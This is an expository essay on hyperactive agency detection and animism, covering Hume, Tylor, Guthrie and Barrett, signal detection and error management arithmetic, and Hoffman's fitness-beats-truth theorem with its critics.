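# Hyperactive agency detection, animism and the accuracy of human judgements about what is an agent

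## The claim that people see too many agents

Hyperactive agency detection is a proposed tendency of people, and perhaps of other animals, to judge on slight evidence that an agent is present or has caused something. The usual example is a rustle in the grass, which might be the wind or a predator. Someone who runs from the wind wastes a little effort, but someone who ignores a predator may die. Many researchers in psychology, anthropology and the study of religion have argued that, because of this difference, natural selection left people with a habit of seeing agents where there are none. Some of them trace belief in spirits and gods to this habit.

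In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin described his dog lying on the lawn one hot, still day while a slight breeze occasionally moved an open parasol. Each time the parasol moved, the dog growled fiercely and barked. Darwin guessed that the dog had reasoned, rapidly and unconsciously, that movement without a visible cause meant a strange living agent was on its territory. He added that the dog would have ignored the parasol if anyone had been standing near it, though he did not report testing this. If he was right, whether a movement suggests an intruder depends on what else could have caused it.

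### What counts as an agent

An agent pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour when circumstances change. It need not be conscious or resemble a human. *Discovering Agents*, a paper on how to define agency formally, contrasts a mouse with a rock. A mouse on its way to some cheese will change what it does if it knows that the ice in its path has become more slippery. A rock lodged in a pipe may happen to be exactly the right size to slow the water, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider, so slowing the water is not its goal.

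The agent boundary is the line an observer draws between agents and everything else, including where one agent ends and its surroundings begin. Two people can agree about how every ant in a colony moves and still draw this line differently, if one counts the colony as a single agent and the other counts each ant as a separate agent.

The psychologist Justin Barrett, who named the best-known version of the theory, uses a narrower definition. According to Saler and Ziegler's *Atheism and the Apotheosis of Agency* (2006), he defines agents as living things that start goal-directed actions because of their own mental states. A homing missile is an agent under the broad definition but not under Barrett's, so a person who reacts to one as an agent has over-detected only by Barrett's definition.

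Writers on the subject also tend to treat four judgements as one: that a thing has a face, that it is alive, that it pursues a goal, and that it has a mind. Strictly, agency detection is only the judgement about goals. Any of the four can be true of a thing when another is false. A doll has a face but is not alive, moss is alive but has no face, a guided missile corrects its course towards a target without being alive, and a ghost, for those who believe in ghosts, is a mind that may have no body.

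Pareidolia is weak evidence that people see too many agents. It means seeing a meaningful form, usually a face, in an object or in random noise, and it is very common and easy to demonstrate. But Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, found no convincing argument that seeing a face in a cloud involves attributing agency or a mind to the cloud. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, also separate human-like appearance from agency. Small children know that a doll is not alive however human it looks, and adults readily credit the weather with human-like agency although it looks nothing like a person. People also correct illusory faces within about a quarter of a second.

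Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human form or mental states to what is not human. Animism is the practice of treating some animals, plants, objects, places or weather as persons, or as having life or spirit. In *Faces in the Clouds*, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie (1993) notes that scholars of religion use animism for belief in spirit beings, while psychologists use it for attributing life to inanimate things. He defines both anthropomorphism and animism as errors, and describes anthropomorphism as the class of apparent humans that have turned out to be illusory. Anthropologists who have lived with animist peoples dispute whether animism is a mistake. Guthrie's definition of anthropomorphism is a problem even for those who share his view, because a catalogue limited to mistakes, however long, leaves out the times when people took something for a person and were right, and the times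 when they overlooked somebody who was there.

### From Hume to Barrett

The claim is much older than the evolutionary argument for it. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), David Hume wrote of "an universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". He said that people find faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, and that unless experience and reflection correct them, they ascribe malice or good will to whatever hurts or pleases them. He attributed this to ignorance and anxiety. People depend on events whose causes they cannot see, such as sickness and famine, and hope and fear keep them thinking about those causes. They then imagine the causes as beings like themselves, because that is what they know best. Unlike the evolutionary argument, this explanation does not assume that one kind of mistake is more harmful than another. Hume also predicted that the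 more accident governs a person's life, the more superstitious that person will be, and gave gamblers and sailors as examples. Because of claims like this, the philosopher De Cruz reads the book as a source of empirically testable hypotheses.

Edward Tylor, one of the founders of anthropology, made animism a central term in the study of religion with *Primitive Culture* (1871), where it meant the belief in spiritual beings. His explanation began with dreams. In Darwin's retelling, someone who does not sharply separate dreams from waking experience may conclude that the figures in a dream really came from a distance and stood over the sleeper, or that the sleeper's own soul travelled and returned with memories of what it had seen. On this view, people reason their way to a belief in spirits from experiences they really had. The dog and the parasol come directly after this in *The Descent of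 Man*, but the example is somewhat different, because the dog makes a quick mistake about a movement and has no theory of souls. Darwin went on to compare human superstitions with the occasional mistakes of animal instincts.

Guthrie introduced the argument that it is better to see too many agents than to miss real ones, and first sketched it in a 1980 article. Andersen (2019) calls that article a classic and gives its thesis as the claim that religious belief is a by-product of an evolved bias to misperceive ambiguous things as human-like agents. Guthrie's 1993 book argues that because the world is ambiguous, perceiving anything means betting on an interpretation. The best bets are those that bring the largest gains if they are right, and for humans the most valuable things to discover are usually other living things, especially people. A hiker does better to mistake a boulder for a bear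 than the reverse. Guthrie borrowed the structure from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God because the possible reward is so much greater than the possible loss. Because occasional large gains outweigh frequent small losses, a good strategy will keep producing errors. He thought other animals did the same, as when horses shy at blowing paper and cats chase leaves.

Some of Guthrie's examples fit his argument better than others. On the evening his publisher accepted the manuscript, he was walking under an umbrella in heavy rain when a horizontal shower hit his legs. He felt indignant at the unfairness, then saw that the water came from a lawn sprinkler. The story does show, as he intends, that people expect fairness from the weather. But unlike his example of mistaking a boulder for a bear, it does not support his argument that missing a real agent can do more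 harm than imagining one, because indignation at rain protects nobody from danger. The story would fit Hume's account just as well.

Barrett proposed that a mental device carries out this strategy. In *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000) he called it the hyperactive agent-detection device, which In-Mind's *Evolution of Religion* explains as a built-in or early-acquired readiness to treat any change in the surroundings as something an agent has done. His book *Why Would Anyone Believe in God?* (2004) calls it the hypersensitive agency detection device, and both names are shortened to HADD. "Agency" suits the 2004 version because that device also responds to traces, which people often see without seeing the agent that left them. A flattened circle in a wheat field, for example, can set it off. Responding to traces also leaves more room for error, since almost any event might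 be a trace of something.

Saler and Ziegler describe the sequence Barrett had in mind. An ambiguous movement or trace triggers the device, and a separate capacity, theory of mind, attributes desires and intentions to whatever the device has picked out. Meanwhile, other mental processes gather more information. If that information is evidence against an agent, the person quickly drops the idea that one is present. If it remains ambiguous, the idea persists and may become a conscious belief.

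Barrett (2007), in *Cognitive Science of Religion*, calls the agency detection device hypersensitive because it needs neither a human shape nor much information to produce at least a temporary impression of an agent. A device that needs little information does not have to be wrong often, since a good birdwatcher can name a species from half a second of song. Barrett repeats the argument, which he credits to Guthrie, that it is better to take a rustle in the brush for an agent than to be eaten by a tiger. But he declines to say that the device gives false results about gods and spirits, because that would require first deciding whether they exist.

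Westh objects to later writers treating Guthrie and Barrett as holding one theory. Guthrie's anthropomorphism covers inkblots, talking animals in cartoons and the legs of tables, most of which have nothing to do with a specific mechanism for detecting agents. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, whose view is close to Barrett's, said that what matters in religion is less like faces in the clouds than like "traces in the grass". Boyer also saw that such a mechanism would help an animal only if the animal soon dismissed false alarms, since constant terror would be harmful. Westh therefore suggests calling the mechanism "agency suspicion".

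The theory is less well regarded than it was. *The cognitive science of religion* (White, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a survey by several of the field's founders, including Boyer, still lists the detection of non-human agency as an area of progress. But it also places the device among the theories that researchers have contested or revised, and describes a dispute over how far it explains belief in supernatural agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks go further and say that almost thirty years of research have produced no evidence for the device. They would replace it with an account closer to Hume's, in which people appeal to minds, slowly and with effort, when they want an explanation and have no simpler one.

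### Hits, misses and false alarms

Judging whether somebody sees too many agents is partly a matter of counting their right and wrong answers, and signal detection theory is the standard way to do this. Suppose an observer goes through 200 trials, 100 of them with an agent present, and says yes or no on each. When an agent is present, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. When no agent is present, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

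Suppose this observer scores 60 hits and 20 false alarms, giving a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.20. The theory assumes that the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial and follows a bell curve, that the curve for agent trials is centred somewhat higher on the scale than the curve for empty trials, and that the observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a fixed cut-off. To recover the curves from the rates, we use *z*, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. *z*(0.60) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.20) is about −0.84.

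Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the two curves:

*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.09.

It measures how well the observer tells agents from empty trials, whatever the readiness to say yes. That readiness is response bias, written *c*, and it measures how far the cut-off lies from the point halfway between the curves:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 0.84), or about 0.29.

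A positive *c* means a bias towards answering no, so this observer is on the cautious side despite reporting 20 agents that did not exist. The same caution shows in the 40 misses and in the total of 80 reports when there were 100 agents to find. Another observer with the same sensitivity could be equally biased towards answering yes.

| Observer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | *d'* | *c* |
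|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards no | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Leans towards yes | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.09 | −0.29 |

Both observers make 60 errors, but the one who leans towards yes has 20 fewer misses and 20 more false alarms. By the reasoning in the story about the bear, this trade is worth making.

In reality, however, predators do not cause half of all rustles. If the cautious observer, with the same hit and false alarm rates, hears 1,000 rustles of which 10 come from an agent, the expected result is 6 hits, 4 misses and 198 false alarms. About 97 per cent of this observer's reports of an agent are then wrong, so anecdotes about imagined bears would pile up quickly even without a leaning towards yes. Yet if the aim is to minimise total errors, even this observer says yes far too readily, since always saying no would produce 10 errors instead of 202. A *c* of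 zero gives the fewest errors only when agents are present half the time. The best cut-off therefore depends on how common agents are and how serious each kind of error is. A person's prior expectation, the probability they assign to an agent being present before they get the current evidence, can therefore move the cut-off, just as fear can.

### Three claims

The popular version of the theory contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

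To test the claim that people over-detect agents, researchers have to know on each occasion whether an agent was there, and record misses as well as false alarms. This is feasible with shapes on a screen but much harder with spirits. The result also depends on whether researchers count first reactions or settled beliefs. People who often start at a noise in the dark, as if someone were there, may almost never become convinced that the house is haunted.

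Another claim is that people over-detect agents because missing an agent harmed their ancestors more than imagining one did. This applies error management theory, which holds that selection favours the less harmful of two errors even if total errors rise. But over-detection could be real and have a different origin. People might want explanations and reach for familiar ones, as Hume thought, or they might have learned from living with other people that a noise in the next room usually comes from somebody. To support the evolutionary claim, a finding has to fit it better than it fits these alternatives.

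The last claim is that a more accurate learner would draw agent boundaries differently. Such a learner sorts the world into whatever categories predict it best across many tasks, without weighing the harms of different errors as humans do. This claim does not follow from the other two. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear still knows what bears are, and a second look corrects the mistake. Two observers draw different boundaries only if they still disagree when they have all the evidence they want, as they might about the ant colony, or about a river that one of them addresses as a person. People may also overlook agents that look and move nothing like themselves, so a learner without that habit could count more things as agents than people do.

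## Evolutionary models of costly and cheap errors

The evolutionary explanation of over-detection begins with a short calculation. An animal hears a rustle and can run or stay. Running costs it 1 unit, in energy and lost feeding, whether or not a predator is there, and always gets it to safety. Staying costs nothing if the noise was the wind and 200 units if it was a predator. If *p* is the probability of a predator, staying costs 200 × *p* on average, so running is the cheaper choice whenever

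200 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 0.005.

The animal should run whenever it puts the chance of a predator above 0.5 per cent. Suppose the chance is 2 per cent and the animal has estimated it exactly right. Over 50 such rustles, the animal would lose 50 units by running every time and an average of 200 by staying every time. So it runs, and on average 49 of its 50 flights are needless. The animal correctly judges that each rustle is almost certainly the wind, though an onlooker might well conclude from its behaviour that it sees predators everywhere.

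The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced error management theory in 2000 to apply this reasoning to human judgement. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, work out the threshold in a general form. Let *z* be the number of times worse the costly error is than the cheap one. Someone who always takes the option with the better expected result should act as if the danger were real whenever

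*p* > 1 / (1 + *z*).

In the rustle example the animal loses 1 unit by running even when the predator is real, so it loses 199 units more by staying than it would have by running. That makes *z* 199 and the threshold 1/200, as before. The threshold falls fastest when *z* is small. It is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally harmful, 33 per cent when one is twice as harmful as the other, and below 5 per cent when one is 20 times as harmful. A slight imbalance in harm is therefore enough to change behaviour a great deal.

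Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use a version that brings in the evidence. Their example is a long, thin object in the grass, in a world with nine sticks for every snake. The rule is to treat the object as a snake when

P(evidence if snake) / P(evidence if stick) > (9 / 1) × (cost of fearing a stick / cost of ignoring a snake).

If the two errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 9, so the sight must be more than nine times as probable from a snake as from a stick before a walker should step back. Haselton and Nettle point out that people should then be biased against seeing snakes, because snakes are rare and, in this case, missing one does little harm. If ignoring a snake is 50 times as bad as fearing a stick, the right-hand side is 0.18. The walker should then step back even when the sight is more than five times as probable from a stick as from a snake. Because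 sticks are also nine times as common, the odds at that threshold are about 50 to 1 that the object is a stick.

### Acting as if something were there

The main objection to using this arithmetic to explain mistaken beliefs is that it doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) give the example of someone who looks before crossing a road while almost certain that no car is coming. The person believes only that a car might be coming, and that belief is true even when the road is empty. Asked to stake their life on whether there was a car, the same person would probably bet that there was none, because a wrong bet would be fatal either way and neither error would be worse than the other. McKay and Dennett call habits like looking before crossing cautious action policies.

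McKay and Efferson define a behavioural bias as making one type of error more often than the other. They define a cognitive bias as having beliefs that depart systematically from those of a Bayesian, who revises each probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The animal that runs at 2 per cent has a behavioural bias but no cognitive one. The same is true of the human body when it coughs with nothing to expel, since false beliefs are not needed to explain coughing.

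Behaviour alone also reveals very little about the beliefs behind it. Someone who bolts at a rustle may overestimate the chance of a predator. They may also estimate that chance correctly but overestimate how bad an attack would be, or how likely it is that this is a place where an attack would be worse than a wasted run. McKay and Efferson show mathematically that raising any of these three quantities makes the cautious choice more likely, and that infinitely many combinations of them would produce the same behaviour. The HADD theory explains the behaviour by only one of them, an overestimated chance that an agent is present, so a record of how often people bolt cannot confirm it.

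Part of the confusion comes from how the theory's defenders use the word "belief". Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the running animal believes a predator is present even though it gives this a probability of only 2 per cent.

McKay and Efferson think error management theory offers something new, but only if it also assumes that something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs. For example, people tend to judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it really will, and Haselton and Nettle explain this by saying that it is better to be ready too early than too late. But a listener could get the same protection by estimating the arrival time correctly and preparing early. Selection would favour the wrong estimate only if something prevented the listener from forming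 the right one, since it would then be better to err on the safe side.

So the theory must explain what prevents accurate belief. McKay and Efferson suggest that the necessary brain circuitry might require too many resources, or that getting better at one task might make people worse at another. They add that the second suggestion is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychology, which usually describes the mind as a set of specialised parts that selection can improve separately. Defenders of HADD also have to explain why an animal ended up with a distorted estimate of the chance of a predator when it could have estimated that chance correctly and run anyway.

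### The case for distorted belief

Haselton and Buss replied to McKay and Dennett's article in the same journal issue with *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009). They accept that selection could have produced cautious action without false belief, but deny that this shows it did. They point out that humans have sweat glands even though dogs cool themselves by panting. Their main example is men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest. A man who wrongly believes that a woman is interested has a stronger motive to approach her and less fear of rejection, and his confidence may attract her.

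This argument may only partly apply to detecting agents in the dark. A hiker convinced that there is a bear may well run harder than one who puts the chance at 2 per cent, so the point about motivation still applies. But the courtship example is most persuasive where the false belief helps to make itself true, and believing that a predator is present cannot make one appear. Haselton and Buss say that their theory does not predict whether selection will act on perception, belief or action, and that researchers have to settle this case by case.

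*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller list of possible constraints. Animals rarely have good statistics on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does, and processing them would be taxing. A built-in bias might work faster, use fewer resources or evolve more easily from existing machinery. Selection also works by small improvements, so it can get stuck at a fairly good solution when reaching a better one would mean passing through worse ones.

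The argument from speed is probably the best of these for rustles, because an animal that stops to calculate may react too late. But a startle reflex is also fast, and it does not require a belief. Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that people are poor Bayesians. This removes one reason to expect accurate beliefs, but it does not show that the resulting errors tend towards seeing agents.

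Lisdorf (2006), in *What's HIDD'n in the HADD?*, argued that the neural evidence does not fit the proposed agency detection device, and that the device is either absent or works differently from what its proponents describe. If he is right, the argument that existing machinery in the brain made biased belief the easy solution is in doubt. His objection does not affect the comparison of harms from the two kinds of error, since an animal can follow the threshold rule with any kind of brain.

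McKay and Dennett raise another difficulty, which they compare to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down make serious mistakes at first but adjust within days. If a detector always exaggerated the chance that an agent was present, the rest of the mind would tend to correct for it in the same way. The exaggeration would last only if the systems that use the detector's output kept a poor record of where the information came from, or had little ability to change how much weight they gave it. Some sensory systems may be like that. Of the candidates they examined, McKay and Dennett accepted only positive illusions, people's flattering beliefs about themselves and their prospects, as false beliefs that selection favoured directly. They treated belief in gods, on Guthrie's and Barrett's account, as a by-product.

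Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes a version of the theory that assumes less is innate, in which selection gave people a general ability to bias themselves towards belief or doubt, guided by experience and by what their culture teaches them. If so, people's readiness to see agents should differ a good deal between communities.

### A model and an experiment that separate costs from bias

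Cautious action and distorted belief can look the same to an observer, so a test has to vary them independently. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) did this in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, first with a mathematical model and then with a matching experiment.

In the model, the world is in one of two states, which can stand for "no agent" and "agent". People know how common each state is and how much each error reduces their payoff. Each person receives a private signal about the state, updates their belief by Bayes' rule and then chooses, more or less reliably, the option with the better expected payoff. People choose one after another, and those who choose later also see and learn from the earlier choices. A cognitive bias makes people perceive some signals as pointing to an agent when an unbiased person would not. People don't know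 about the bias, so they don't correct for it in themselves or when learning from others.

Whether such a bias misleads people depends on its strength, as a calculation with Bayes' rule shows. Suppose there is no agent, but an observer initially puts the chance of one at 1 in 3 (33.3 per cent) and assumes that each signal is right 60 per cent of the time. A signal for an agent raises the belief to about 43 per cent, and a signal against lowers it to 25 per cent. Without bias, 40 per cent of signals wrongly point to an agent, and the belief after one signal averages 32.1 per cent, slightly closer to the truth than before. If a mild bias raises the share of wrong signals to 45 per cent, the average is 33.0 per cent, which is still a slight improvement. If a strong bias raises it to 60 per cent, the average is 35.7 per cent, so the observer becomes, on average, more confident in an agent that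 does not exist.

Better evidence weakens the effect. When observers take signals to be right 90 per cent of the time, a bias that raises the share of wrong signals from 10 to 20 per cent pushes the belief up on average only while it is below 1 in 8. Above that, the belief falls on average. Efferson and colleagues show mathematically that beliefs often evolve in the correct direction unless the bias is strong, although any bias stops them from getting arbitrarily close to the truth. In their simulations, which ran 100 lines of 201 people for each combination of settings, beliefs moved consistently away from the truth only when the bias was strong. A person with a mildly hyperactive detector might therefore keep being startled by noises for years while growing steadily more confident that the house is empty.

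For the experiment they recruited 670 people at the University of Zurich, who produced 3,365 guesses in 100 sequences. In a typical session one participant rolled a die, out of sight of the others but within their hearing, to set the state to red with probability 1/3 or blue with probability 2/3. The other 34 then guessed the colour one at a time. Each had first received a private signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. The experimenters varied three things, which gave eight versions of the task:

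- **Costs.** In the symmetric version a right guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the asymmetric version the stakes rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red.
- **Wording.** In some sessions the instructions described the results of the red state as the work of an agent ("We will reward you", "We will punish you"). Otherwise a participant's income simply rose or fell.
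- **Social information.** Participants either saw the earlier guesses or did not.

Changing the costs had by far the largest effect, raising red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 per cent. The threshold rule predicts a rise of about this size even if beliefs are not distorted. With equal costs, someone guessing alone should never choose red, because even a red signal makes red only 43 per cent likely. Doubling the cost of one error lowers the threshold to 33 per cent, so the same person should follow the signal and guess red about 47 per cent of the time. Participants chose red more often than predicted in both versions. Careless guessing or a particular dislike of losing 6 francs could explain some of the excess.

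Seeing other people's guesses did not reliably change the average number of red choices, but it changed how those choices were distributed. When the costs were asymmetric, they roughly cancelled the greater likelihood of blue, and early guesses could tip a whole sequence towards one colour. A group can therefore share a mistake even if none of its members has a cognitive bias, which is another possible origin of a widespread belief in an unseen agent.

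The agent wording had no detectable effect. This counts against the idea that any hint of an agent sets off a strong bias, but it is a weak test of HADD. The participants heard a die being rolled and knew that it decided the colour, so they had little reason to suspect that an agent did. The "we" in the instructions most naturally meant the experimenters, who were real and paid out in both states. Efferson and colleagues accept that the wording may have failed to activate an existing bias, or activated it too weakly to measure. They suggest a more forceful design in which real people act as unseen agents and imitate nature.

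### False links that survive alongside real ones

The threshold rule deals with one kind of noise at a time. In 2009 the evolutionary biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko published a model of superstition that also covers an animal surrounded by many kinds of events, only some of which are related to danger. Inside Science, a science news service, explains the model with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. The bet is good if the chance of a cat multiplied by the benefit of hiding from it is greater than what the mouse loses by hiding.

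A false link can persist, as in this example with invented numbers. A mouse loses 1 unit by hiding, but hiding saves it 100 if there is a cat. Rustling grass means a cat 4 times in 100, and creaking branches never do. A mouse that can tell the two sounds apart should hide only when it hears the grass. A mouse that cannot, and hears both equally often, faces an average chance of 2 per cent, so hiding saves it an average of 2 units for each 1 it loses. It should hide from both sounds, and it will go on hiding from creaking branches all its life, because it gains more by hiding from rustling grass than it loses by hiding from creaking branches. If creaking were ten times as common as rustling, the average chance would fall below 0.4 per cent and the mouse would do better to ignore both.

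According to Johnson and colleagues, the model produces such errors mainly when the real association is moderate. This makes sense because a very reliable sign is seldom wrong and a very unreliable one is not worth acting on. Foster and Kokko concluded that superstitious behaviour is inevitable in all organisms, including humans.

They made no assumptions about what animals believe, so the model can apply to bacteria as well as to people. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless summarise it as showing that evolution should favour mechanisms that overestimate how likely a noise is to signal a predator. The calculation does not need an overestimate. The mouse may judge the average chance of 2 per cent correctly, but it cannot tell the sounds apart. Better hearing would end its superstition without changing how cautious it is.

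Some animals distinguish cause from coincidence better than the word "superstition" suggests. The psychologist Peter Killeen reported in 1977 that pigeons could detect whether an event had resulted from their own actions or from chance as well as humans could. Foster and Kokko's argument is strongest for events that an animal meets too rarely, or perceives too poorly, to learn the difference. They also take the animal's categories as given, so their argument doesn't show whether selection tends to make those categories accurate.

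### How cheap is a false alarm?

Everything so far assumes that imagining an agent costs little. Haselton and Nettle list the cost of needless vigilance as "low" and the cost of missing a hostile person or group as high in the table where they apply their theory to unseen agents, but they give no measurement of either.

The result is quite sensitive to this number. The two observers from the discussion of signal detection distinguish agents from empty trials equally well, but one leans toward answering yes and the other toward answering no. Suppose each hears 1,000 rustles, 10 of them from predators, and runs whenever their answer is yes. Missing a predator still means a loss of 200 units.

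| Observer | Flights | Predators missed | Total cost if a flight costs 1 | Total cost if a flight costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leans towards yes | 404 | 2 | 804 | 2,420 |
| Leans towards no | 204 | 4 | 1,004 | 1,820 |
| Never runs | 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When the penalty for fleeing is 1 unit, the observer who leans towards yes does best, as expected from error management theory. When the penalty is 5, the observer who leans towards no does best, although missing a predator is still 40 times as bad as fleeing. The result reverses because fleeing is worthwhile only when the probability of a predator exceeds a threshold, which is 2.5 per cent at a penalty of 5. Predators cause only 1 per cent of rustles, so the observer then needs some positive evidence before fleeing is worthwhile. Leaning towards yes is better only if the proportion of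 noises made by agents exceeds the threshold.

Johnson and colleagues argue that biases should be the norm throughout the animal world, because the two errors will almost never have exactly the same cost. But the table shows that unequal costs alone do not determine the direction of the bias.

The best support for the idea that false alarms do little harm is a 1992 model of foraging by Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein. Animals in the model assess the danger of predators imperfectly, and those that are too cautious feed poorly. Bouskila and Blumstein found a "zone of tolerance", a range in which overestimating the danger reduced an animal's prospects only slightly, and by less than predation could. This supports erring on the side of caution, but the result is about a modelled forager. Johnson and colleagues, including Blumstein, also note in *The evolution of error* that the size and even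 the direction of the best bias vary with circumstances. For example, an animal close to starving may die if caution makes it miss too many meals.

Most animals can look before they run, which takes less effort. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by running and 0.1 units by glancing, and a glance shows whether a predator is there. At a 2 per cent chance of a predator, an animal that looks first loses 0.12 units per rustle on average, against 1 unit for always running. If looking first also gets it caught in one out of ten real attacks, the average loss rises to about 0.52 units, still roughly half the loss from always running. Being quick to suspect an agent therefore does little harm when a second look follows. A detector that went straight from a rustle to a firm belief would lose most of that advantage.

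When the imagined agent is a person, a false alarm can do much more harm than a missed meal. Haselton and Nettle recognise that unwarranted suspicion of hostility in members of one's own group would have led to damaging conflict. Treating a harmless neighbour as an enemy may also make him one. The witch trials of early modern Europe, which Efferson and colleagues mention, killed thousands of innocent people whom others took for agents of Satan. Most of that harm fell on the accused, however, and selection on a tendency to accuse depends largely on how much accusing harms the accuser and the accuser's relatives.

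## Whether selection favours accurate categories

The calculations about rustles and snakes take an animal's categories as given and concern how readily it should act on a suspicion. A nervous animal may see predators everywhere, but predators exist, and the animal is right to treat them as a kind of thing. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts even this. According to his interface theory of perception, natural selection shaped the senses to guide useful behaviour, and what people perceive need not resemble anything that exists independently of them. Mark et al. (2010) compare perception to a computer desktop. An icon helps its user open or delete a file, but its colour, shape and position generally don't resemble anything in the hardware or software.

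If Hoffman is right, the category "agent" may have helped human ancestors to survive without marking a real division in the world. Over-detection would then be hard to define, because there would be no fact about whether an agent had been present.

### The fitness beats truth theorem

The main mathematical argument for the interface theory comes from Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a group that includes Hoffman. They imagine two animals competing for territories or food. Each option produces a sensation, and several different states of the world can produce the same one. Both animals know how common each state is, how often it produces each sensation, and how much it is worth to them in survival and offspring. They differ in how they use this knowledge:

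- **The "truth" animal** works out the single most probable state behind each sensation. It then picks the sensation whose most probable state is worth most.
- **The "fitness-only" animal** averages the worth of every state that might lie behind a sensation, weighted by probability, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensations, which we can call smell A and smell B.

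| Food | How common | Worth | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

By Bayes' rule, something with smell A is rich with probability 1/13, fair with probability 9/13 and poor with probability 3/13. For smell B the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth animal therefore takes A for the fair food and B for the poor one, and chooses A. On average this earns it

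(1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5.

The fitness-only animal notices that B is worth more on average, because it has a better chance of being the rich food:

(1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6.

In a large population the truth animals would die out. The theorem generalises the example to *n* possible sensations. Across all possible payoffs and frequencies of the states, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates is at least (*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1), which is 50 per cent for 5 sensations, 80 per cent for 11 and 98 per cent for 101.

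"Truth" is a misleading name for the losing strategy. Both animals have the same senses and the same correct probabilities, but the loser ignores every state except the most probable one. It would stay put at a rustle that is probably the wind. The animal that ran at a 2 per cent chance of a predator was following the fitness-only strategy. So the theorem shows that acting on one's best guess is a bad policy when the payoffs are uneven, not that the winner perceives the world less accurately.

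Hoffman's group sees the result as an argument against the standard view in vision science, which is that perception infers states of the objective world. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) concludes that a strategy that does not try to estimate the true state does better than one that does. But the winning strategy still uses the probabilities of the possible states, even though it does not choose one of them.

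### What the theorem assumes about payoffs

The truth animal can do as well as its rival only when both strategies favour the same option. The proof treats this agreement as a coincidence with a probability of 2 / (*n* − 1), which shrinks as the number of sensations grows. This is plausible if payoffs can differ greatly between neighbouring states, and Prakash and colleagues do allow payoffs to be almost arbitrary and unrelated to how common the states are. In nature, though, similar things tend to have similar consequences. Two leopards of about the same size at about the same distance are about equally dangerous, so the payoff of the most probable state is often close to the average payoff, and the two strategies will often agree. If each sensation had only one possible cause, they would always agree. We can therefore learn little about the payoffs that animals actually face from a probability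 taken over every conceivable payoff.

Prakash and colleagues have good reason to expect that some payoffs won't keep rising with the amount of a resource. An animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much. But a payoff that rises and then falls is still far more regular than one that varies at random.

They also say that the theorem covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. Suppose the rich food spoils and becomes worthless. The average for smell A falls to about 3.5 and the average for smell B falls to 2.6, so A becomes the better choice. An animal that remembered only the old averages, 5 and 6.6, would go on choosing B. To switch, it has to recalculate the averages, which requires knowing which foods each smell might indicate. Worden (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*. He argues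 that the fittest possible animal would choose its actions as if by solving an equation that resembles Bayes' theorem, and that fitness therefore requires truth.

Another objection concerns the simulations that Hoffman's group ran before proving the theorem. In a discussion at Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, one complaint was that the simulations pitted accurate perception of payoffs against accurate perception of resources in a game where payoffs determine the winner. Hoffman replied, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that perception represents neither payoffs nor objective features accurately, and is only good enough to beat the competition. This reply fits poorly with the theorem, in which the winning strategy calculates average payoffs exactly.

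### Many tasks for one set of senses

The most damaging reply to the interface theory rests on the fact that animals do more than one thing. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, since both are equally bad for that purpose. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell these pools apart, which it can't do if they look the same.

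Berke and colleagues tested the idea by adapting the earlier simulations. Each simulated animal saw 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green, according to a rule it inherited. It always knew what each quantity was currently worth and chose the colour with the higher expected value. Animals whose choices were worth more left more offspring, with occasional mutations, and the simulation ran for 1,500 generations of 1,000 animals. A rule counted as accurate if it gave all the low quantities one colour and all the high quantities the other.

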